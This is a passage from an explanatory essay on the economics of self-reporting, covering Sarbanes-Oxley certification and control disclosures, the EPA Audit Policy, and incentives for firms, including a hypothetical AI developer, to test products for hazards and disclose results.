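Later studies disagree about whether reporting became more conservative after the Act. *The effect of SOX on audit quality*, using Basu's measure, found significantly higher conservatism over the ten years after the Act than over a similar period before it. But *The effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on Reporting Conservatism* (Peters, 2022), which covered 30,731 annual observations from 5,773 American companies from 1999 to 2006, found that conservatism declined. It is a master's thesis and deserves less weight than a journal article, but a contrary result from a sample that large suggests that the choice of method matters a lot.

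Japan adopted a similar law, which requires certificates from managers and reports on controls, and penalizes false reports. *Accounting Conservatism and Income Smoothing after the Japanese Sarbanes–Oxley Act* (2024) found that Japanese companies became more conservative afterwards and smoothed their profits less from year to year. However, the rules took effect in 2008, when companies also had many real losses to record because of the financial crisis.

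None of these studies establishes that accounts became too cautious. If executives were overstating profits before 2002, some extra caution would have corrected an existing bias. Excessive caution also harms investors, because those who sell shares because of understated profits lose money, as do those who buy because of overstated ones.

### Less risk-taking

Overdeterrence would also affect what companies do. An executive who is personally liable for the accounts may avoid projects that are hard to value, or risk in general. Researchers usually look for this in companies' spending on research and equipment, their cash holdings and the volatility of their share prices.

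Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking*, compared American companies with foreign ones before and after the Act. Several measures of risk-taking fell significantly in the United States relative to the other countries. Unlike Lobo and Zhou's study, this one has a comparison group, but it doesn't separate the Act's effect from the effects of other conditions specific to the United States in 2002, including the shock of the scandals themselves.

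The study by Bargeron and colleagues also can't separate the effect of certification from the effects of the Act's other provisions. They list several that could discourage risk, including a larger role for independent directors, greater liability for directors and officers, and the rules on internal controls. The size of the decline in risk-taking depended partly on the structure of a company's board before the Act, which would be hard to explain if certification alone had caused the decline. Dey (2010) praised the analysis in a published discussion of the paper, *The chilling effect of Sarbanes-Oxley*, but warned that the question is difficult to answer and that the evidence should be interpreted cautiously.

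Litvak (2007), in *Did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?*, proposed a cleaner comparison that gets around the lack of American companies outside the Act. Some foreign companies list their shares in the United States in a way that brings them under the Act, and others list in a way that doesn't. Litvak matched each company of either kind with a similar company from its home country that had no American listing. But foreign companies under the Act are subject to all its provisions, so even a perfect version of this test would measure the effect of the whole Act rather than the effect of the executives' signature alone.

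*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers on the Act and found that its direct costs had been substantial, especially for smaller companies, but had fallen over time. According to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), the paper concluded that many of the dire consequences critics had predicted hadn't occurred, but that it was difficult to show that the Act had been beneficial overall.

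### Weaknesses that companies kept to themselves

Congress intended section 404 to warn investors about weak controls before the accounts went wrong. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tested whether it does, using companies that had restated their accounts and whose errors could be traced to control weaknesses. They examined the reports on controls that these companies had published with the original, wrong accounts. This method is useful because every company in the sample had a weakness to report.

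Only 32.4% of the firms had reported a weakness in their internal controls. The other firms and their auditors had declared the controls effective. The share of firms that reported a weakness fell over time.

Some of these companies may not have known about their weaknesses, which are much easier to see after a restatement. But Rice and Weber found that the companies that stayed silent had more reason to. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money from outside, were larger, or paid their auditors more for services other than auditing. A company about to sell shares loses more by admitting that its accounts may be unreliable, and an auditor with a lucrative consulting contract may be reluctant to upset the client. Companies were more likely to report a weakness when their auditors put in more effort or when management had recently changed, perhaps because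 a new finance chief can blame the weakness on the previous one.

The 32.4% may not hold for all companies with weak controls, because the sample includes only those whose weaknesses led to a restatement. The others might have reported their weaknesses more often, perhaps because reporting a problem led them to fix it.

### What happened to companies that gave warning

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, followed 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness in their controls in advance, and 314 of the other 525 acknowledged one when they restated. Excluding the 211 that never acknowledged a weakness, 30% had reported one in advance, close to the share in the earlier study.

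The question was whether silence cost the companies anything. The researchers compared what happened to the two groups after their restatements, allowing for the size of the error, how long it had lasted and how the share price reacted. They found no evidence that silent companies were more likely to suffer. Companies that had given a warning generally did worse, by the amounts in the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, the press release for the study:

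| After the restatement | How much likelier for companies that had warned |
| --- | --- |
| SEC enforcement action | about 6% |
| Class action by shareholders | 5 to 10% |
| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15 to 26% |
| New auditor | 6 to 9% |

These figures are probably percentage points, though the release is ambiguous. If they are relative increases, the differences are smaller. The evidence on SEC action is weaker than that on the other outcomes.

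Rice and colleagues think that an earlier warning makes it hard for executives to claim later that they didn't know about the problem. It may also help the SEC identify cases it can win. The pattern was the same among companies that showed signs of having misstated their accounts on purpose, where the case for punishing silence is strongest.

Alternatively, the companies that gave warnings may have been in worse shape to begin with. Rice and Weber had already found that reporting a weakness was more common among companies with poor financial health or earlier accounting problems. Either could lead to lawsuits and dismissals regardless of what the company disclosed. The statistical controls reduce this problem but can't remove it.

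The comparison also covers only companies that restated, so it misses one possible benefit of honesty: reporting a weakness may lead a company to fix it and avoid a restatement. Suppose that a company with weak controls has a 10% chance of a restatement if it stays silent, and that the chance of a class action after a restatement is 10% for silent companies and 17% for those that gave warning. A silent company then has a 1% chance of a restatement followed by a class action. If reporting the weakness cut the chance of a restatement to 5%, the combined chance would fall to 0.85%. If reporting cut it only to 8%, the combined chance would rise to 1.36%. Rice and colleagues can't tell these cases apart, so their results show a penalty for having warned among companies that later restated, but don't show that warning was a mistake on average.

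### Criminal charges in practice

The first chief executive to stand trial for false certification was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital company that had inflated its profits by billions of dollars. Weston Smith, one of its former finance chiefs, had pleaded guilty in 2003 to charges that included false certification. Scrushy argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on all counts. Although he had signed the certification, prosecutors still had to prove that he knew the accounts were false.

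Charges and convictions under section 906 seem to be rare, though reliable counts are hard to find. Dishonest executives can still be punished, because knowingly publishing false accounts is usually securities fraud as well, and prosecutors can charge that instead. The certificate therefore adds little to the expected penalty for deliberate fraud, apart from making it harder for the executive to claim that she never read the accounts.

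Dismissal is a more common punishment than prison. *Shine a Light*, a study, found that the Act made companies more likely to replace their chief executives after restating their accounts. A board can dismiss an executive without proving that she knew about an error, so the knowledge standard in section 906 doesn't protect her job.

### Why caution and silence can coexist

Suppose a finance chief knows that her company has a material weakness, which has a 10% chance of leading to a restatement. Losing her job would cost her $5 million. If admitting the weakness beforehand makes her 20 percentage points more likely to be dismissed after a restatement (within the range in the table), the admission costs her 10% × 20% × $5 million, or $100,000 on average.

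Suppose this executive, like the one in the developer example, would give up $20 million to avoid a conviction. If she certifies an annual report that she knows contains a false statement about controls, she in principle risks prosecution under section 906. If the chance of conviction is one in 1,000, the expected cost of silence is $20,000. She is better off silent unless the chance is above one in 200. A longer maximum sentence would make little difference. Even if it doubled what she would give up to avoid conviction, the expected cost of silence would be only $40,000. A fall in the share price after the admission would give her more reason to stay silent.

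If she writes off the customer's $10 million debt too late, she risks a restatement and her job. Writing it off too early doesn't involve admitting a failing, and she is unlikely to be sued for understating one year's profit. The penalties therefore encourage her to be cautious when reporting profits, even though the consequences of admitting a weakness discourage her from disclosing problems with controls.

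The two decisions also affect each other. If the accounts turn out to be false, prosecutors have to prove that the executive knew. Her report of the weakness is useful evidence for them and for shareholders' lawyers. Admitting a weakness therefore raises her expected penalty for any later error in the accounts, even an honest one if a court might mistake it for a lie. Requiring proof of knowledge protects honest signers, but it also benefits executives who leave little record of what they knew.

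Rice and colleagues call for stricter enforcement of section 404 but concede that it would be difficult because assessing controls involves so much judgment. It is easier to prove that a finance chief judged poorly than that she lied. But if the SEC punished every missed weakness regardless of what she knew, she would have a reason to declare her controls ineffective over minor defects, much as banks file reports on harmless customers.

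Regulators can't tell how many weaknesses go unreported from the number that companies report. That number fell in the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and regulators didn't know whether controls had improved or companies had stopped reporting weaknesses. Weber suggested that executives had been more forthcoming when they had recently seen their peers in handcuffs. More recently, Audit Analytics linked a large increase in its section 404 figures to new guidance on shell companies that raise money to buy other businesses. The guidance led to many restatements, so the increase doesn't show that executives had become more willing to warn investors in advance.

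## Pollution: when an honest report exposes the firm to a fine

A factory that reports breaking its emission limits immediately admits to an offence that carries a fine, whereas a company that admits to weak financial controls may suffer for it later, if its accounts turn out to be wrong. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, cites a 1990 finding that American state agencies required 28% of air pollution sources and 84% of water pollution sources to report on themselves. The law penalizes false reports as well as the pollution. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, built an early model of a firm that faces both penalties and decides how much to pollute and how much to admit.

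Regulators want these reports because inspectors miss many violations. Agencies generally treat a factory as compliant until they can show otherwise. In 1979 the General Accounting Office estimated that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Another early estimate was that 65% of industrial sources broke their air limits, but only 11% of the time, so an inspector visiting on an ordinary day would usually find nothing wrong.

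### A discount for coming forward

As in Polinsky and Shavell's example of the $99 fine, a factory that cares only about money will confess if that costs it less than the expected penalty for silence. With a fine of $100,000 and a 20% chance of detection, it will accept a certain fine of just under $20,000, say $19,900. Writing r for the fine on an admitted breach, and q and F for the chance of detection and the full fine as before, the factory reports when

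r ≤ q·F.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that such a discount need not weaken deterrence. A factory deciding whether to break the limit compares what it would save with r or q·F, whichever is lower. If r equals q·F, a breach costs the same on average as it did without the discount, so the same factories break the limit.

The state, however, spends less on inspections. Take 1,000 factories, of which 300 would save more than $20,000 by breaking the limit, and let an inspection cost $5,000. With r at $20,000, and assuming that factories tell the truth when they are indifferent, the two systems compare as follows:

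| | Inspections only | With self-reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factories breaking the limit | 300 | 300 |
| Inspections | 200 | 140 |
| Cost of inspections | $1 million | $700,000 |
| Fines collected | $6 million | $6 million |

The state saves by not inspecting the 300 factories that have confessed. It still has to inspect 20% of the other 700, even though they are all innocent, because otherwise no factory would have a reason to confess. If inspectors sometimes make mistakes, every factory they punish for a false report is innocent.

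Kaplow and Shavell found two further advantages. Risk-averse firms are better off with a certain fine than with a gamble. The state can also deter people from staying silent by threatening them with prison, and it seldom has to carry out the threat because offenders confess.

The main cost of self-reporting is paperwork. In the example, the state collects 300 small fines instead of 60 large ones. If each payment costs more than $1,250 to process, the extra paperwork costs more than the state saves on inspections. The savings also depend on how violations are detected. Police officers at a junction can see every illegal left turn, so letting drivers confess to theirs would hardly reduce the number of officers needed.

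In practice, many violators don't confess. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount for confessing is often too small. Some firms underestimate their chance of being caught or don't realize that they have broken a rule. Others know that inspectors are unlikely to catch them. If a remote factory has only a 5% chance of being caught, staying silent costs it $5,000 on average, so it has no financial reason to confess and pay a fine of $19,900.

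Firms can also make themselves harder to inspect. Heyes gives the example of American inspectors who have to begin outside the perimeter fence, using remote sensors. If the sensors work less well at a distance, a firm can lower its chance of detection by buying more of the surrounding land. The discount then has to be larger to persuade the firm to report.

### When a higher fine leaves the pollution running

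Livernois and McKenna (1999), in *Truth or consequences*, asked why so many firms obey pollution limits when the expected penalties are so low. Heyes cites figures from a 1988 paper showing that Connecticut recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221. Livernois and McKenna's explanation is that low fines can raise compliance when firms have to report their own breaches and regulators can make them fix what they report.

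Heyes illustrates the mechanism with a pollution-control machine that comes unplugged, by accident or on purpose. A factory that reports this has to pay to plug the machine back in, while one that keeps quiet goes on polluting unless an inspector notices. If the fine for the breach is too high, factories stop reporting and more machines stay unplugged.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let f be the fine for the breach, which the factory pays whether it confesses or inspectors catch it. Let R be the cost of the repair, and L an extra fine for concealing the breach. A factory that inspectors catch has to pay all three. It therefore reports when

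f + R ≤ q·(f + R + L).

If q is 20%, R is $15,000, L is $100,000 and the breach fine f is zero, reporting costs the factory $15,000 and silence costs $23,000 on average, so it reports and repairs the machine. If f rises to $20,000, reporting costs $35,000 and silence costs $27,000 on average, so the factory keeps quiet. For every 100 broken machines, the higher fine cuts the number repaired from 100 to 20, because factories then repair only the ones inspectors find.

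The higher fine does give the factory more reason to maintain the machine, because a breakdown now costs it $27,000 instead of $15,000. But even if better maintenance halved the number of breakdowns, 40 machines would still be polluting. The low fine works best when most breakdowns are accidents that factories can't do much to prevent. In the working-paper version, *Truth or Consequences?* (1996), Livernois and McKenna even concluded that, under conditions they considered plausible, the cheapest way to achieve a given level of pollution is to set the fine for non-compliance at zero. The penalty for concealment then has to provide the incentive.

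This seems to contradict Kaplow and Shavell, who want the heaviest possible penalty for offenders who stay silent and are then caught. The conclusions differ partly because, in Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, the harm is already done and a confession only saves the cost of an inspection. In Livernois and McKenna's model, a report also stops the pollution, so losing one does more damage.

The other difference is that in the machine example, f falls on honest and dishonest factories alike, so raising it makes honesty more expensive. Kaplow and Shavell's regulator sets the fine for confessing separately from the fine for being caught, and can always keep the first low enough that firms confess. With f at $20,000, raising L, the concealment fine, to $140,000 would be just enough to make factories report again. The conflict arises when the regulator can't raise L that far, because the law caps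 it, courts are reluctant to impose it, or the firm can't pay it.

Economists call the underlying principle marginal deterrence. The penalty for the worse of two offences should exceed the penalty for the lesser one by enough to deter people from committing the worse one. Heyes applies the idea to oil tankers. If the penalty for a spill is too heavy, a captain may not report it, hoping that nobody will trace the oil to his ship, and his silence delays the clean-up.

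Both models assume that firms lie whenever lying is profitable. Heyes cites evidence that some firms would report breaches even if nobody enforced the rules. A high fine for the breach doesn't make these firms report less, and a discount for confessing reduces fine revenue without producing any extra reports from them.

### Fines that discourage firms from looking

A firm can report only the breaches it knows about, and finding them can take a lot of work. Occidental Petroleum estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four plants in Texas. Many companies therefore audit their own operations for environmental problems, but an audit creates documents that a regulator can use against the company.

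A costly review of the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state health department then used the company's own disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, note that the department would never have known about the emissions without the review, and use the case to show why firms may prefer not to look for violations.

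In their model, a firm has to investigate before it can fix a problem, and investigating raises the chance that the regulator will find out. Suppose that a factory causes $300,000 of harm, and that the chance of detection is 15% if it hasn't audited itself and 30% if it has. To give a factory that has done an audit the right incentive to fix the problem, the expected fine must equal the harm, so the fine has to be $1 million. Now suppose there is an even chance that fixing the problem would cost $200,000 or $500,000, and that only an audit can reveal which. The factory's average costs, before paying for the audit, are:

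| | Fixing costs $200,000 | Fixing costs $500,000 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No audit | $150,000 in fines | $150,000 in fines | $150,000 |
| Audit | $200,000 for the repair | $300,000 in fines | $250,000 |

The audit is worth $50,000 to society, because half the time it leads the factory to spend $200,000 preventing $300,000 of harm. But the factory is $100,000 worse off even if the audit is free. If the problem is too expensive to fix, the audit only doubles the expected fine. If the problem is worth fixing, the repair costs more than the fines the factory would have expected to pay without the audit.

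Under a negligence rule, which fines the factory only for problems worth fixing, the factory still loses $25,000 from a free audit, down from $100,000. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose charging a higher fine to firms that haven't investigated, which would be $2 million in the example. Ignorance would then cost the factory $300,000 on average, and an audit would save it $50,000, exactly what the audit is worth to society.

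Regulators usually can't observe how hard a firm has looked, so the paper proposes three indirect signs of effort. One is how the regulator discovered the violation. If inspectors find an incriminating internal document, the firm has probably investigated, so the fine should be lower. Suppose 70% of the audited firms that get caught are caught with such a document, compared with 20% of the others. With the same detection rates of 30% and 15%, the right fines are one and a third times the harm with a document and eight times the harm without one. (The published example gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but the expected fines equal the harm only at one and a third.) In the factory example, the firm that wrote down its problem would pay $400,000, and the firm with no records would pay $2.4 million.

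Under another approach, a firm that reports a violation pays a fine equal to the harm, while a firm that regulators catch pays much more. This works if a firm can't report anything without first investigating and can't misstate what it finds. Pfaff and Sanchirico doubt that firms would be so honest. A firm might disclose its smaller problems in the hope that regulators would then leave it alone, or invent a moderate problem to distract them from a serious one it suspects.

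The last, which they call inverse negligence, is an extra fine for any harm the firm would have fixed if it had looked. It penalizes ignorance, whereas the criminal rules for executives and polluters penalize people who knew. A regulator would need to know what each repair would have cost, but wouldn't have to rely on the firm's account of how carefully it searched.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

By 2000, 21 American states had passed laws that limited the use of companies' environmental audits in court, and some also offered immunity for problems that companies found and corrected. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a narrower Audit Policy in December 1995 and revised it in 2000. It lowers the fine for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. The policy is a guideline for the agency's own enforcement decisions.

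Under the 1995 terms, a firm had to discover the violation through a systematic auditing programme, disclose it within ten days without prompting from the government or a private plaintiff, and correct it within 60 days. It also had to prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. The policy excluded repeated violations and any violation that had caused or might cause serious harm.

A firm that met all the conditions paid none of the "gravity" component, the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation is. A firm that met every condition except finding the violation through a systematic programme received a 75% reduction. Crowell & Moring's *EPA Unveils Significant Changes to Its Audit Policy Procedures* lists nine conditions in the later version, with the same two levels of reduction, and says the agency will recommend against criminal prosecution in most cases. According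 to Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, the agency also promises not to ask routinely for audit reports that might trigger an investigation, which addresses the fear that an audit will become evidence for the prosecution.

A related EPA policy gives small businesses 21 days to disclose a violation, counted from when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that one may have occurred. A business that never looks for violations is less likely to trigger the deadline, so the deadline speeds up disclosure without giving the business a reason to investigate.

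Even waiving the whole gravity component may not be enough to make firms disclose, because they still pay the rest of the fine, which is meant to take back what they saved by breaking the rule. Suppose a $100,000 fine consists of $30,000 for those savings and $70,000 for gravity. With the full waiver, a firm that discloses pays $30,000, so disclosure lowers its expected fine only if the chance of detection is above 30%. With the 75% reduction, it pays $47,500, and the chance has to be above 47.5%. At the 20% chance in the earlier example, a firm that considers only the fine would stay silent in either case. The cost of correcting the violation gives it another reason to stay silent.

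In December 2015 the agency moved disclosures to an online portal called eDisclosure, which handles routine cases automatically. EPA (2015) said this would make the process faster and more efficient for firms and the agency. In May 2018 the agency promised renewed emphasis on the policy. Disclosures had risen by 75% since the portal opened, to about 545 a year, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018).

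EPA's website still offered reduced penalties under the policy in June 2026. Kelley Drye's *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* argues that companies were more willing to examine themselves and disclose violations under George W. Bush and in Donald Trump's first term, because they had less reason to fear heavy-handed enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts the opposite if weaker enforcement means a lower chance of detection, because the expected penalty for staying silent falls. Both could be right if gentler treatment reduces the penalty for admitting a violation by more than it reduces the expected penalty for hiding one. The 75% increase doesn't show whether gentler enforcement led to more disclosure, because the period covers parts of two administrations and the portal had made disclosure easier.

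### Minor confessions and serious breaches

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined the cases that firms had filed under the Audit Policy and found that the policy had encouraged firms to discover and disclose violations, but that these were minor compared with the ones the agency found in its own inspections. The later figures are consistent with this, since more than half of the roughly 545 annual disclosures concerned emergency-planning law, which mostly requires companies to tell local authorities about the chemicals they store.

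This supports the objection that leniency rewards trivial confessions while serious breaches stay hidden, but it has other possible explanations. Inspectors look for serious violations, so the ones they find are likely to be worse than average. The policy also excludes violations that may cause serious harm, so a firm with a serious problem gets no discount for admitting it. Firms would therefore disclose mostly minor violations even if they were all honest about the ones that qualified.

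Other evidence is more favourable. Sarah Stafford's 2005 study of hazardous-waste facilities found that the federal policy and similar state policies had improved compliance, and later research found that firms which disclosed voluntarily went on to comply better. However, firms choose whether to disclose, and a firm that has just hired a conscientious environmental manager might both disclose and improve without the policy having caused either. The agency's own evidence is weaker. In 1999 it surveyed a small number of participating companies, which were generally satisfied, but the survey didn't include companies that had decided not to disclose.

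A regulator can make it unprofitable to confess to a small breach to cover up a large one. In the version of Kaplow and Shavell's model with several offences, the fine for confessing rises with the harm, and firms that admit to worse offences are less likely to be inspected. Suppose the largest possible penalty is $1 million, and the fine is $50,000 for admitting a minor breach and $200,000 for admitting a serious one. The regulator then inspects 20% of the factories that report no breach, about 16% of those that admit a minor one, and none of those that admit a serious one. A factory that admits only a minor breach when it has committed a serious one pays $50,000 immediately and has a 16% chance of paying another $950,000. It therefore pays about $200,000 on average, the same as the fine for admitting the serious breach.

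A factory that admits a minor breach should face almost as many inspections as one that reports nothing. If the regulator took the admission as a sign of good character and stopped inspecting, the factory could conceal a serious breach for $50,000. The scheme also needs a discount for admitting serious breaches, which the Audit Policy doesn't offer. And it assumes that factories know what they have done, so it doesn't address a factory that stays ignorant of its breaches by avoiding an audit.

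Discounts can also be too large. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct*, argue that where deterrence is already weak, reducing penalties for firms that report themselves can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this by setting the fine for reporting a breach equal to the expected penalty for not reporting it, but that expected penalty differs between firms. An 80% discount on a $100,000 fine leaves $20,000, which equals the expected penalty for a factory with a 20% chance of detection. For a factory with a 50% chance, the same discount cuts the expected cost of a breach from $50,000 to $20,000, so a breach that saves $40,000 becomes profitable.

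The Audit Policy limits this danger by making firms repay what they saved, provided the agency estimates the savings correctly. But repayment also gives firms that are unlikely to be caught a reason to stay silent, as in the example of the firm with a 20% chance of detection.

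## Product hazards and the incentive not to test

An inspector might measure a factory's pollution even if the factory avoids auditing itself. But a product hazard can stay hidden until someone gets hurt, and often only the manufacturer can find it before then. If the law punishes manufacturers only for hazards they knew about, they may prefer not to test for them.

### The decision to test

Suppose the AI developer from the first example hasn't yet tested its model. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. A perfect test costs $1 million, safeguards cost $20 million, and the expected penalty for a danger that exists and goes unreported (q·F) is $400 million.

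If the developer tests, it pays $1 million for the test. One time in ten it finds the danger, reports it and pays for safeguards, which adds $2 million on average. Without a test, it can tick "safe" and hope, or tick "dangerous" and pay for safeguards that it probably doesn't need. The average costs under two rules are:

| | No test, ticks "safe" | No test, ticks "dangerous" | Tests first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
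| Liable only if it knew | $0 | $20 million | $3 million |
| Liable whether or not it knew | $40 million | $20 million | $3 million |

If the harm is $400 million as before, a developer under the knowledge standard saves $3 million by not testing and leaves everyone else with an average loss of $40 million. Raising the penalty makes no difference, because a developer that doesn't test never pays it. If the developer is liable whether or not it knew, its best option without a test costs $20 million, so it tests and saves $17 million.

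Writing t for the cost of the test, a developer that is liable either way tests when

t + p·D < the smaller of D and p·q·F.

With these numbers, that holds for any probability of danger between about 0.3% and 95%. Below that range, the danger is too unlikely to be worth a $1 million test, and above it, the developer might as well add the safeguards without testing.

### Tests that miss things

Real tests miss some dangers. Suppose the test never raises a false alarm but detects only 60% of real dangers. After a clean result, the chance of danger is still about 4.3%, which is below the 5% reporting threshold, so the developer ticks "safe". Its average cost, including penalties for missed dangers, is $18.2 million, only slightly less than the $20 million it would pay for safeguards without a test. If the test detects fewer than about 55% of dangers, a developer that is liable either way won't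 buy it.

A knowledge standard reverses the developer's preference about test quality. If the developer must test but can choose how, a perfect test costs it $3 million on average, while a test that can't find anything costs $1 million. The weak test saves the developer $2 million and gives it a clean result to show to a court or a customer.

Sellers have a reason to choose easy tests even when they face no penalty. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who picks a test in private and then decides whether to publish the result. Some tests produce no usable result, so a seller whose item fails can claim that the test was one of these. Buyers therefore pay a reduced price for any item without a published result. The seller's best pass/fail test passes any item worth more than that reduced price.

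Suppose that items are worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely, and that half of all tests produce no result. The seller then sets the pass mark at about $41, below the average value of $50. If only a tenth of tests produce no result, buyers are more suspicious of items without a certificate and pay less for them, and the pass mark drops to about $24. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could make certificates more informative by imposing a higher standard.

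### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that requiring firms to publish test results, an obvious remedy for hidden results, can discourage testing. It studied sellers who can test their products more easily than buyers can, and concluded that they will test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but might not if it is compulsory.

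Suppose a heater is worth $100 to a buyer if it is safe and $40 if it isn't, both are equally likely, and testing is free. If sellers must publish any result they have, a seller who tests will get either $100 or $40, an average of $70. A seller who doesn't test also gets $70, because buyers know he isn't hiding a bad result. Testing doesn't raise a seller's average revenue, so a risk-averse seller would refuse to test.

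When sellers are allowed to keep bad results secret, they all test. If buyers still paid $70 to a silent seller, any seller could test in secret, publish a good result and hide a bad one, and receive $85 on average. Buyers work this out, treat silence as an admission of a bad result, and pay a silent seller only $40, even one who hasn't tested.

That result depends on testing being free. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assumed that testing costs money, and that it costs some firms less than others. In their model, each firm makes a different product and doesn't know how much harm it causes without testing it. Buyers know the range of possible harm, but some firms never test because it is too expensive, so buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has bad results or none. A firm with bad results can therefore conceal them by staying silent.

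They found that firms test more when disclosure is voluntary, for two reasons. A firm that tests can suppress a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test suffers from buyers' suspicion of silence. Whether the extra testing is worth having depends on its cost. Suppose that production is free and that buyers want 10 − x − h million units, where x is the price in dollars and h is the harm, also in dollars, that they expect from each unit. The firm does best with a price of (10 − h)/2. If h is equally likely to be 0 or 8, the outcomes are:

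| What buyers believe about the product | Firm's profit | Buyers' gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless (h = 0) | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| Unknown (h = 4 on average) | $9 million | $4.5 million |
| Harmful (h = 8) | $1 million | $0.5 million |

If the firm has to publish its results, a test raises its average profit from $9 million to $13 million and the buyers' average gain from $4.5 million to $6.5 million. The test is worth $6 million to society but only $4 million to the firm, so the firm won't run it if it costs $5 million.

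If the firm can keep bad results to itself, the test is worth at least $8 million to it, so it tests, and society gains $1 million. But the firm would also run a test costing $7 million, and then society would lose $1 million. This example leaves out another drawback of voluntary disclosure. When some firms don't test, buyers underestimate the harm from a firm that is hiding a bad result, and may buy too much from it. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, but they couldn't find a simple way to say when each one is.

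The analysis also covers firms that have to compensate injured customers. If a firm pays only when it was careless in making the product, it takes enough care to avoid paying, so the results stay the same. If it pays for all harm regardless of care, customers no longer need to worry about the risk, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. The firm still has some reason to test, because knowing its likely liability helps it set the right price. As in the developer's case, liability that doesn't depend on knowledge removes the advantage of ignorance, if the firm can afford to pay.

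### Monitoring that produces evidence

The developer tested when it was liable regardless of what it knew, because it could fix whatever it found. But a company that monitors its employees for fraud often finds offences it can't undo. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) showed that such a company may avoid monitoring even if it is liable for every offence. As Kraakman summarises her argument in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), monitoring lowers the company's expected liability by preventing some offences but raises it by making the rest easier to prove.

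In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, five employees of a company that doesn't monitor them commit an offence and the authorities detect one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees offend but the authorities detect half of them, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring therefore loses the company money even if it is free, and the loss grows with the fine, from $5 million when the fine is $10 million per offence to $50 million when it is $100 million.

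The argument assumes that the government may obtain what the company learns. In the United States, prosecutors can subpoena corporate records, and companies can't refuse by claiming the constitutional right against self-incrimination. For example, a securities firm that records its brokers' calls to deter fraud also creates evidence that prosecutors can use against the firm.

Even when monitoring prevents enough offences to lower a company's expected fines, the company may do too little of it. In a second version of the example, monitoring cuts the number of offences from five to two and raises the chance of detection to one in three. If each offence causes $1 million of harm, monitoring saves other people $3 million. But if the fine is $3 million, which is the harm divided by the new chance of detection, monitoring saves the company only $1 million in expected fines. The fine would have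 to be $9 million for the company to save $3 million too. The company would then expect to pay $3 million for each remaining $1 million offence, and might give up useful business to avoid those fines. Arlen and Kraakman's discount for companies that monitor avoids this conflict.

Making a company liable only when an employee was careless creates a similar problem. Kraakman cites a 1995 paper in which Chu and Qian found that the company then has a strong incentive to keep its monitoring records from the court, because the records may prove carelessness.

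### The duty to report hazardous products

American product-safety law holds companies responsible for some things they didn't know, so that they don't benefit from ignorance. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) once they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

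A company can face a civil penalty only for a "knowing" violation, but the Act defines the word broadly. A company is also presumed to know what a reasonable person in its position would have known, and what it could have learned by taking due care to check what it was told. A manufacturer that throws away complaints unread is therefore treated as if it had read them.

This "should have known" standard can lead a firm to test even if courts apply it only occasionally. Suppose a court sometimes finds that a developer that didn't test should have known about the danger, and imposes the full penalty. Testing costs the developer $3 million on average, so it tests if the chance of such a finding is above 7.5%. If safeguards cost $200 million instead of $20 million, testing costs $21 million on average and the chance has to be above 52.5%, so the standard gives firms the least incentive to test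 when a bad result would be most expensive for them.

According to CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*, a company must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, though a company that is truly uncertain may spend a reasonable time investigating. On another CPSC page, the staff advise, "when in doubt, report." The regulations make this easier by allowing a company to report a possible hazard while specifically denying that its product is defective (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

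Reporting a doubtful hazard still costs a manufacturer more than filing a needless suspicious activity report costs a bank, because the report may lead to a recall. Arnold & Porter (2008) described a voluntary CPSC programme for companies that wanted more certainty, which set objective criteria for reporting and gave participants a safe harbour from civil penalties.

### Two companies accused of reporting late

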